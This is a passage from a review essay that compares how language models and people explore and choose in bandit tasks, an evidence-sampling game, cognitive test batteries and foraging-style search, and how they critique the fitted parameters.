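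Doubling β would lower the chance of choosing B to 17%, and halving it would raise the chance to 40%. A higher β therefore means less random choice. Zhang and colleagues often use β as a label for random exploration itself, so readers can easily mistake a higher β for more random choice. Most of their statements agree with the formula. The exception is their statement that o3-mini with high reasoning explored less randomly than people. Its β was 0.42, slightly below the human 0.44, so its choices were if anything slightly noisier, though the gap is too small to mean much.

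In the same example, a player with GPT-4o mini's fitted parameters would choose B, the lesser-known machine, 35% of the time, slightly more often than a person would. The parameters show that this is only because the model's choices were noisier. Its uncertainty bonus was slightly negative, so uncertainty about B made the model less likely to choose it.

### Results in the stable task

| Player | β | φ | ρ | Regret over ten choices |
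|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking out loud | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 16.6 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 11.9 |
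| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 | 14.0 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 14.7 |

More reasoning raised both β and φ in all five models tested with less and with more reasoning, meaning that the models chose less randomly and gave more weight to uncertainty. The uncertainty bonus also rose in all five under a second choice rule, which fitted the reasoning models better than the softmax rule did. Changing the temperature of the three older models did not significantly change their fitted values, so the effect of reasoning is unlikely to be a by-product of randomness in the output.

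Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings models to roughly human levels of both kinds of exploration in this task. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but several other models exceeded human levels. The uncertainty bonus was more than twice the human average for o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and more than three times for DeepSeek-R1. People also differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did, with a standard deviation in the uncertainty bonus of 0.85 across people and at most 0.5 across the runs of any one model. Because of this difference in variation, even a model that matches the average person would be a poor substitute for a group of people.

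More surprisingly, reasoning increased regret for Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, although it made all of them look more like directed explorers. This is probably because exploring loses points. With averages drawn this way, the two machines differ by 11.3 points on average, so a player who tries each machine once loses about 11.3 points even if every later choice is right. If the first machine gives 15 points, a player who knows that rewards can be negative may reasonably guess that the other is worse and never try it. In a game of ten choices, this works well enough for two models with no sign of directed exploration to match people on regret.

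When Zhang and colleagues extended the stable task to 300 choices, the models with advanced reasoning had regret close to UCB's. More exploration was worthwhile once the models had enough choices left to use what they learned. An evaluator who had seen only the ten-choice game might have concluded that reasoning makes some models worse at this kind of problem.

### Results in the drifting task

| Player | φ | β, full rule | β, simplest rule | Regret over 300 choices |
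|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.98 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking out loud | −10.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | −2.76 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.42 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | −3.46 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1,678 |
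| o3-mini, low reasoning | −6.56 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | −4.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | −4.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning | −2.93 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.46 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 1,532 |
| UCB | −9.98 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 2,308 |

Reasoning clearly helped in this task. With little or no reasoning, the models had 1.7 to 2.4 times as much regret as people. More reasoning lowered regret in all five models tested both ways, and three configurations matched people. The standard errors are large, about 170 to 430 points, because each configuration had only 15 runs, but they are smaller than the gap between 1,500 and 3,000 points. People also did much better than UCB, which assumes that the averages stay fixed.

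People and models also differed in how often they chose the machine that looked best, a measure that requires no choice rule. People's rate stayed fairly steady over the 300 choices, while the models' rate fluctuated, typically peaking around the 50th choice. UCB had a similar early peak. Zhang and colleagues think that the models and UCB committed too early to certain machines, as if the averages were fixed, and switched only after much contrary evidence.

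The fitted uncertainty bonus is weak support for the study's best-known contrast between people and models. It was 0.88 for people and negative for every model, which appears consistent with the previous result, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the reasoning models failed to direct their exploration effectively.

A model with a negative φ could still be exploring deliberately but tracking its uncertainty in a different way. UCB is the textbook directed explorer, but its fitted φ was about −10, lower than all but one of the model configurations. UCB measures uncertainty mainly by how few times it has chosen a machine, while in the researchers' formula, uncertainty about a drifting machine grows with the time since the player last chose it. A player who goes by the number of choices can therefore look, under the researchers' formula, like one who avoids the unknown.

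The human figure is also less reliable than it looks, because whether people seem to seek uncertainty depends on how the analysis handles perseveration, their tendency to repeat their last choice. When Zhang and colleagues left perseveration out of the rule, people's uncertainty bonus dropped from 0.88 to 0.16, with a margin of error of about the same size. Witte and colleagues found that people avoided uncertain arms in a similar drifting task.

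The estimates of randomness also depend on the rule. Every model had a lower β than people under the full rule, and so looked noisier, but nine of the eleven model configurations had a higher β than people under the simplest rule, which has only β, and so looked less noisy. A likely cause is that the machine with the highest estimated payoff is often also the one the player knows best. A player who keeps choosing it could be following payoffs closely or avoiding uncertainty, and a rule with terms for both has to split the effect between them.

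### Fitting human choice rules to other choosers

Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They simulated players who followed the softmax rule with human-like settings, fitted the rule to the simulated choices, and recovered those settings. The method therefore works for players who choose by the rule. They also fitted the rule to standard algorithms in the 300-choice version of the stable task, to see how the method performs on players who choose differently.

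β came out of this test well. For an algorithm that takes the best-looking machine but chooses at random on a set share of turns, it fell steadily from 0.70 with no random choices to 0.01 with 90%. φ did not. It was 3.25 with no random choices, about −4.5 with 10% and 27 with 90%, even though this algorithm never takes uncertainty into account. An uncertainty bonus of 3 can thus come from a simple greedy player, which makes it risky to treat DeepSeek-R1's 3.61 in the shorter game as proof of curiosity.

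The researchers respond that the parameters are a projection that places each player at the nearest point on a human scale without assuming that it thinks like a human. This is fair, but two players can be near the same point for different reasons. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) leaves a similar question open about its softmax fits, where an extreme value may mean that models are unusually deterministic or only that the softmax rule describes their choices poorly.

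Zhang and colleagues also fitted a rule that measures how fast a player's exploration fades. By that measure, o3-mini stopped exploring too soon, although its uncertainty bonus in the softmax fit was more than twice the human one in the ten-choice game. A player who checks each machine early on and explores little after that could produce both results. A single number for how much a model explores would not show that pattern.

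The findings that need the least modelling are the most dependable. Reasoning greatly lowered regret in the drifting task and changed the fitted values in a consistent direction in the stable one. It is still uncertain whether the models use less directed exploration than people when payoffs drift.

### Separating evidence from conclusions

In a bandit task, it is hard to tell whether a player lost points by choosing the wrong tests or by misreading their results. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) presents a game that separates the two. The player sees four buttons, which each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button, and only this answer is scored. In each round, up to three of the buttons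 are hidden, so the player has to choose among the rest.

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, the chance that it is biased rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If it shows green, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 6%.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy by working backwards from the final answer through all 490,314 combinations of results that a game can produce. A perfect player would name the right button in 42% of games with 2 presses and 83% of games with 15, or about 68% across all lengths. With these settings, the best press is always the available button that is currently most likely to be the biased one. (With a weaker bias or fewer hidden buttons, this rule can fall slightly short of the best.)

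From this the researchers calculate two losses for each player:

- Sampling loss is the perfect player's success rate minus the success rate of someone who sees only this player's evidence but draws the best possible conclusion from it.
- Inference loss is that second success rate minus the player's actual one.

The paper reproduces one game that shows the difference. The model had pressed A four times and seen three reds, pressed C seven times and seen five, and pressed B and D twice each and seen one red on each. Each red multiplies the weight of evidence for a button by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each green by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. That gives 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 for A, 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76 for C, and 0.36 each for B and D, so A had a 44% chance of being the biased button and C had 29%. The model compared the shares of reds and chose A, which was the best choice on this evidence. But after 15 presses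 that choice was still more likely to be wrong than right, in a game that a perfect player wins 83% of the time. Bad luck or hidden buttons may explain some of that, but over many games luck averages out and the loss from the model's sampling remains.

### Where people and models lose accuracy

Fifty people took part in a live competition, and 46 of them completed 100 games each. The researchers ran at least 1,400 games under each of 36 combinations of model and setting, more than 50,000 in all. Eight of the models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had adjustable reasoning effort and played at both low and high settings. These were among the stronger models of 2025.

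People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, each named the right button in about 61% of games. The losses below are in percentage points.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | about 61% |
| Eight reasoning models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 | about 60% |
| The same eight, low effort | about 8 | about 14 | about 46% |

People chose their tests almost perfectly and lost most of their accuracy in the final answer. The models at high effort lost most of theirs in choosing tests, and several matched or beat people at inferring the answer. Every model in every setting lost more accuracy through its choice of tests (sampling loss) than people did on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 conditions.

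More reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by 3.0. Part of this difference arises because poor tests lose fewer points in this game than poor conclusions do. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, one of the worst samplers, had a sampling loss of 12.6 points, whereas a player who ignores the evidence in the final answer can lose around 40. But inference loss also fell more in relative terms, as high effort removed nearly four-fifths of it and little more than a third of the sampling loss.

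The models put effort into sampling, the harder part of the task, but this effort helped less than reasoning about the final decision. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on its sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on its final decisions, yet it gained less from the reasoning it did while sampling.

GPT-5 would have done better on this task with narrower exploration, whereas GPT-4 needed wider exploration in the early bandit failures, where it settled on one button and never tried the rest. Every press in this task is exploration, and the best choice is the button that already looks most likely to be the biased one. A player who spreads presses evenly, or who looks for the least-tested button, learns more slowly. At low effort, GPT-5 chose its tests almost without regard to the evidence, and the average chance that the button it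 pressed was the biased one stayed near 25%. At high effort, that chance reached 61% by the end of the longest games, but the button it finally named had an 80% chance of being right, so it often tested another button even when it could identify the likeliest one.

People kept closer to the best rule than the models did, especially when the most likely button was hidden and they had to choose another. The interface may have helped them, because people played a graphical version that accepted only valid presses, whereas a model could waste a round by naming a hidden button or giving an answer in the wrong format. Guiomar and colleagues repeated their comparison of low and high reasoning effort without the games that contained such errors and got much the same result. This supports their finding that reasoning helps inference more than sampling, but doesn't show how much of the gap between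 models and people comes from wasted rounds.

The researchers also tested only one version of the game. With a weaker bias or a different number of buttons, a different way of sampling might be good, and people's habits might work less well.

### The same score by different routes

People and reasoning models both succeed about 60% of the time in this game, but they have different weaknesses, so the success rate alone is a poor guide to improving either. People could gain nearly 6 points by drawing better conclusions from the tests they already run, while models could gain less than 3. Choosing better tests would raise the models' score by about 5 points but help people very little. A scaffold that chose the tests for a model might therefore raise its score more than further reasoning about the answer would.

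Guiomar and colleagues then fitted their own choice model, with parameters for memory, the use of evidence, fixed preferences for certain buttons and attention to which buttons were hidden. Zhang and colleagues also applied a human-style model to machines, but Guiomar and colleagues tested theirs in more ways. For every player they fitted, the model predicted unseen choices better than a simple count of that player's habits did. Games simulated from the fitted values also reproduced the players' inference losses closely (correlation 0.95) and their sampling losses fairly well (0.75).

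The researchers then looked for signs of the fitted quantities inside gpt-oss-20b. According to the fit, the model was stubborn at low effort, meaning that it gave early evidence too much weight. In one example game, the evidence first favored button C, then shifted to A around the eleventh round. At high effort, the model's internal activity moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A. At low effort, it stayed near the C pattern, as the fit had predicted. This goes further than most such studies in connecting a fitted rule to a model's internal activity, but the example is one game from one model, and the researchers note that the link is only a correlation.

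Training a model on human choices did not give it the human strategy. Guiomar and colleagues tested two versions of Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Both performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models without that training. However, both had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and most other models tested that way also did badly.

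## Batteries of cognitive psychology tests

A battery is a set of different tests given to the same players. Using several tests helps because a player's result on one task may depend on the details of that task. A battery produces a profile of each player, which may show that a model earns as much as people on one task but takes far more risks than they do on another. It also lets researchers check whether a trait is general. If the models that explore least in one task also explore least in several others, low exploration is probably a property of those models. Otherwise, it may be a product of the task.

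This check only works if at least two tasks score the same trait, and the main batteries for language models do not score exploration in more than one task. *CogBench* (2024) scores it in one of its seven tasks. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 tasks, none of them a bandit or foraging task. The batteries are more useful for judging how human-like models are in general and how far to trust a behavioural score.

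### Exploration within a wider profile

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran CogBench on 35 models, from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4. The benchmark's seven tasks give ten measures of behaviour as well as performance scores.

| Task | What the player does | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which urn a ball came from | Weight given to prior odds; weight given to new evidence |
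| Horizon task | Chooses between two slot machines, with one or six free choices | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that swap payoffs every 18 to 22 turns, and rates its confidence | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | Chooses within four pairs of machines | Learning rate; learning more from good news than from bad |
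| Two-step task | Chooses a planet, then an alien to trade with | Planning with knowledge of how the task works |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and more money later | Preference for immediate gains |
| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon that may burst | Risk taking |

On each measure, 0 is a player who chooses at random and 1 is the average person. For exploration, the researchers took the first free choice in each game of the Horizon task and fitted a regression:

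tendency to choose a machine = a × (its lead in average payoff) + b × (long game) + c × (lead × long game)

"Long game" is 1 if the player has six free choices and 0 if there is only one. In games where the player has seen one machine less often than the other, b is the score for directed exploration. It measures how much a longer game adds to the appeal of the lesser-known machine, regardless of the payoffs. In games with equal information, c is the score for random exploration. It measures how much a longer game changes the influence of the payoffs. For example, when one machine is 10 points ahead, a player might pick it 90% of the time in short games but 75% of the time in long ones. This counts as random exploration because payoffs influence the player's choices less in long games.

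The balloon task, like the Horizon task, shows that a performance score can hide differences in behaviour. The base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 performed equally well but were at opposite extremes of risk taking.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that larger models performed better overall and planned more in the two-step task. The amount of training data made no substantial difference. Models trained from human feedback, which makes them more likely to give answers that people prefer, behaved 11.7% more like people on average across the ten measures. Prompting five models to reason step by step improved their probability estimates by about 9%, and prompting them to step back and consider general principles more than doubled their planning score. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not separately examine how size, human feedback or prompting affects exploration.

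Later evidence suggests instead that training on human feedback makes models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants that developers made from them. They measured how much probability each model gave to what 208,021 participants in psychology experiments did. The assistants did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The effects are small, but for instruction-trained Qwen models they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

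Both results could be right, since a model's average scores can move closer to human ones while its predictions of individual responses get worse. The newer study is better evidence of the training's effects because it compares each assistant with its own base model. Agents are almost always built on models with this kind of training, so there is little reason to expect newer agents to become more human-like by default.

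### Human effects with different errors

Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Their 13 tasks cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, reasoning about other minds, and judgement of one's own accuracy. For each task, they compared the models with human data from an earlier study.

The 2-back task shows that models can reproduce a human effect and still perform differently from people. The player sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to answer "match" wrongly when the letter appeared recently but not two places earlier. But the models also wrongly answered "match" for 32.8% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people, even though the earlier letters were still in the prompt. The difference remained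 when the researchers excluded 16 models that gave nearly the same answer every time.

This difference persisted in larger models. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters had a false alarm rate 35 percentage points higher than people's, although with so few models the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 64 points. Size helped more in the Stroop task, where the player has to name a colour and ignore a conflicting colour word. Conflict raised the error rate by 37 points across all models and by 5 points in people, but the nine larger models were only about 4 points worse than people. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one human standard deviation from the human average, and this distance did not shrink consistently as models got larger.

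In the wagering task, the player classifies a string of letters, then bets one or two sweets on being right. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet, which looks like a fixed attitude to risk. Hou and colleagues then reran 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty of them chose the same label at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. A model that always presses button A in a bandit task might have the same habit, and would look like a model that does not explore.

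Hou and colleagues also tested whether their task groups reflect shared traits. They checked whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group help predict its score on one task, once its general level is known. The groups did not reliably improve the prediction, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The test could probably have found groups as distinct as those in people, because in simulated data with groups that strong, the real groups beat at least 95% of random ones in 97 of 100 trials. So a label such as "working memory" identifies where a task came from but may not name an ability that a model carries from one task to another, and the same could be true of "exploration".

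These results come from open models that answered each question once, on text versions of the tasks that no human participant took. Only three of the models reasoned before answering. On the 2-back task, those three were the only ones that separated true matches from other recent letters better than people did, so the false alarms may be weak evidence about current agents, which usually reason.

### Better scores and different habits

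Models can also outperform people while behaving differently from them. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three gambling and sorting tasks to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They also recruited 360 people in Xi'an, 120 for each task, with an average age of 19. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the original tasks.

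Only one of the three, the Iowa Gambling Task, is a bandit task. The player makes 80 choices among four decks of cards. Two decks pay more each time but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run than the other two. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to the results of the UCB algorithm. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about evenly between the two better decks, while each model favoured one of them. Those two decks had the same average payoff, so neither approach lowered expected winnings.

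Li and colleagues fitted a choice model to these results and found that the language models chose the option with the highest learned value more consistently than people did. They describe the less consistent human choices as random or exploratory. The fit cannot separate random choices from exploratory ones because, unlike the Horizon task, this task does not compare short and long games.

The Cambridge Gambling Task measures risk taking. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score on the colour of the box that hides a coin. The models nearly always chose the more common colour, which people did less reliably, but the models' bets varied widely.

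| Player | Usual bet, as a share of the current score |
|---|---|
| People | About 25% when the boxes were 6 to 4, rising steeply as the odds improved |
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% at all odds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% |
| GPT-4o | Generally below 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Typically below 30%, with some rise at the best odds |

Li and colleagues judge these bets against a strategy that always stakes 95%, because it gives the highest expected score. This is an odd standard for good judgement, because at odds of 6 to 4, one win and one loss at that stake leave the player with just under 10% of the starting score (1.95 × 0.05). People's smaller bets at poor odds look sensible by comparison. The player also knows the odds in advance and learns nothing from a large bet, so betting heavily is not exploration. A model could bet heavily in this task and still try very few options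 in a bandit task.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must find a hidden rule for matching cards, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct answers in a row. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more correct matches than people. Those four models made more errors by keeping to an old rule than by chance slips, while people made more chance slips. Even a perfect player applies the old rule once after each change, because it can't yet know that the rule has changed. A player who makes almost no slips will therefore show mostly errors of this kind, even if it isn't reluctant to explore.

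### Predicting a choice and making one

Researchers can also try to train a model to behave like people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including the Horizon task. Centaur gave the choices of new participants in those experiments a geometric mean probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' models of each task.

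A high score of this kind does not show that a model explores like a person. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a game in which one button gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 choices. A person might press the first button 53 times, notice the change and press the second button for the remaining 47 choices. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would get 98 of 99 predictions right. But if the same rule played the game itself, it would press the first button every time, even after the swap.

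In the prediction test, the person does the exploring, and the model predicts each choice from a record of the person's earlier choices and their payoffs. A model that plays alone has to choose when to try something new, and it gets only the results of its own choices. Suppose 30% of people try the lesser-known machine at a certain point. A perfect predictor gives that choice a probability of 30%, but if it always plays its most likely answer, it will never explore at that point.

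In an early version of this approach, *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) fitted the first LLaMA model to human choices from the Horizon task and simulated the first free choice of each game. Like people, the fitted model showed more directed and more random exploration in long games than in short ones, while plain LLaMA showed neither effect. The experimenter dictates the four choices before the first free one, so the simulation tests a single choice more than a sequence of choices.

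The evidence conflicts on whether Centaur explores like people. When Binz and colleagues let it play the Horizon task with its own choices fed back to it, its earnings and directed exploration were similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found no sign that Centaur behaved differently in short and long games. It also didn't improve over the course of a long game as people do. The difference between short and long games is well established in humans, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirms it in pooled data from 1,392 people.

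Binz and colleagues measured directed exploration directly, by fitting an information bonus. Namazova and colleagues counted how often Centaur chose the better machine, which also depends on noise in its choices and on how well it reads the payoffs. Centaur might therefore give a human-like bonus to machines with uncertain payoffs but still fail to reproduce how human choices change over a game, which would make it an unreliable stand-in for a participant.

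Results from other tasks add to the doubts. In the game with swapped buttons, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama. But when it played alone, it adapted less well than a simple learning algorithm, and in some runs it never switched. This comparison did not include people. In the card-sorting task, which was not part of its training, Centaur made far more errors than people.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave Centaur and four general models a game in which players choose their own goals. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe. A surprise test then covers all six. The 175 human participants spread their attempts across the potions and succeeded on 40% of turns and 64% of test questions. During learning, Centaur succeeded less often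 than people and changed potions more often, so its training had not made it behave like people in this game.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B beat people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they tended to repeat a recipe once they found one that worked. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and prompting it to reason made its drop on the test smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored widely and was nearly perfect on the test. Nobody had told the players about the test, and the game did not reward learning every recipe, so repeating a success was not a mistake. The results show that people, unlike most of these models, were curious beyond what the game rewarded.

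Some critics have suggested that Centaur's predictions rely on simple patterns in the sequence of choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with smaller models trained on the same data. When they replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases, the predictions fell below chance on average across 27 experiments, so the models do use payoffs and other task information. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new participants in familiar experiments, though larger models were better on unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet stress that a model can predict choices well without explaining how people make them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the related objection that Centaur reproduces the human mix of strategies in the two-step task but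 has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some people use.

### From a test score to a long task

No published study appears to have tested whether a battery's exploration score predicts how an agent explores in long tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown that their tests predict models' behaviour elsewhere. There is some evidence of this kind for people. For example, their risk taking in the balloon task is related to the risks they report taking in daily life.

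The closest test that uses a battery is *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025), which compares cognitive test scores with results on question-and-answer benchmarks and on interactive language games such as Taboo. Scores for executive functions, such as working memory, and for social skills were more closely related to results on the games than on the benchmarks. This suggests that battery scores can be informative about performance on tasks with several steps. But the study covered only nine models and measured success, not exploration. General ability could also produce such a relationship. In CogBattery, one broad dimension closely tied to model size accounts for 39% of the variation in scores, so the same models would tend to score highly on almost any two tests of ability.

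Agents have habits that persist across tasks. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of agents working on public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. After adjusting for the task and the scaffold, they found 79 features of behaviour and language that were stable within tasks, consistent across them and different between models. One group of features describes how regularly an agent states a plan before acting, and agents that did this more often also succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38). None of the six traits the researchers identified measures exploration.

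The same study shows that a convenient test can be a poor predictor of behaviour at work. Zhao and colleagues compared the traits with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. Even among questionnaire scores and traits that seemed to describe the same thing, the strongest correlation was 0.20, in the opposite direction to the one expected. A bandit task may predict behaviour better because it records choices instead of self-descriptions, but that needs testing.

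There are reasons to expect only a weak relationship between scores on these batteries and how agents explore in their work. The batteries use short tasks with a fixed list of options and usually no tools, unlike most of the work that agents do. Even among people, where Anvari and colleagues found reliable correlations between exploration tasks, one task accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in another. If the link in models is equally weak, a study would need nearly 200 models to have a good chance of detecting it, and the score would help little in predicting what any one agent will do. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent explores in long tasks will learn more by counting the different approaches it tries in those tasks.

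## Foraging and open-ended discovery

In a bandit task, the options stay the same and the player can return to any of them without delay. An agent at work more often has to decide how long to pursue a line of inquiry that is yielding less and less, when starting another takes time. Biologists have long studied this decision in animals looking for food.

### When to leave a patch

In patch foraging, food comes in clumps, such as berry bushes. An animal eats from one patch, finds less food as the patch empties, and eventually leaves to look for another. Under the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the animal does best by leaving when its current rate of intake falls below the average rate for the whole environment (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020, *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*). That average includes the time spent travelling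 between patches.

Suppose every bush yields 10 berries in the first minute and two fewer each minute after that, and the next bush is always a four-minute walk away.

| Minutes at each bush | Berries in the last minute | Total from the bush | Average per minute, walk included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 3.3 |

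The picker does best by staying four minutes. The fourth minute brings 4 berries, more than the average of 3.5 per minute, but a fifth would bring only 2. Small mistakes matter little here, since staying a minute too long loses about 5% of the berries. If the walk took two minutes, the picker should leave after three, because the average would rise to 4.8.

The theorem assumes that the forager already knows the average rate, so it can leave a patch simply because the food is better elsewhere. Leaving is exploration only when the forager does not know what the other patches hold and goes partly to find out, which is closer to an agent's situation at work.

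People and other animals roughly follow the rule, but they typically stay too long. Kilpatrick and colleagues show that even an ideal forager, if it were unsure how rich each patch was, would stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (2026) suggests another reason for long stays, which is that they can be a form of exploration. In its mathematical model, a forager that seeks information stays at least as long as one that seeks food, because the information gained by waiting runs out more slowly than the food.

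### Patch-like tasks for language models

No one seems to have published an experiment that tests language models on the standard patch task and compares their leaving times with the theorem's predictions. Researchers have done this with other artificial agents. The neural networks in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) stayed 15.8 steps too long on average. But they learned to forage from rewards in the task itself, so we can't infer from them how a model trained on text would behave.

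*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares 764 people with Llama-3.3-70B in a game where foragers risk capture. On a scale of locations from 1 to 9, people playing alone chose 4.94 on average and the model chose 4.26, a more cautious position. When prompts gave the model various attitudes to risk, its average rose to 5.48, which is less cautious than people were. The experiment measures caution and how easily a prompt changes it, but not when a forager leaves a patch.

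Searching for information is a closer match. Information foraging theory, which *Information Farming* (2026) summarises, applies Charnov's theorem to people looking things up. Under this theory, they should leave a website once the expected gain from staying falls below the average gain elsewhere. An agent with a search tool faces much the same choice.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what seven agents do when a search tool stops working. The agents had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts from a small collection of paragraphs. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with an irrelevant paragraph. The agents judged 97% to 100% of these results useless, but most agents kept searching. After five results in a row that it judged useless, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped and answered on only 1 of 284 questions. When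 the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

This looks like an extreme case of staying too long, though the set-up differs from a patch task. The source was useless from the start rather than gradually depleted, and leaving it usually meant answering from memory. The basic prompt also didn't mention the limit on actions, so the agents may have seen no downside to searching further. But telling them about the limit did not solve the problem. The three smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tended to answer on the last action allowed. When the researchers doubled the budget from eight actions to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth and got no more answers right.

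One version offered a second search tool that worked, which is more like having another patch to go to. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools in only 17% of questions by the fourth action.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop much sooner, but did not improve its decisions about when to stop. With extended reasoning, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions when the source was dead, compared with 11% without it. When the source would have recovered after two failures, the model gave up before seeing any real results on 47% of questions. No people did the task, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes are specific to models.

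### Searching memory

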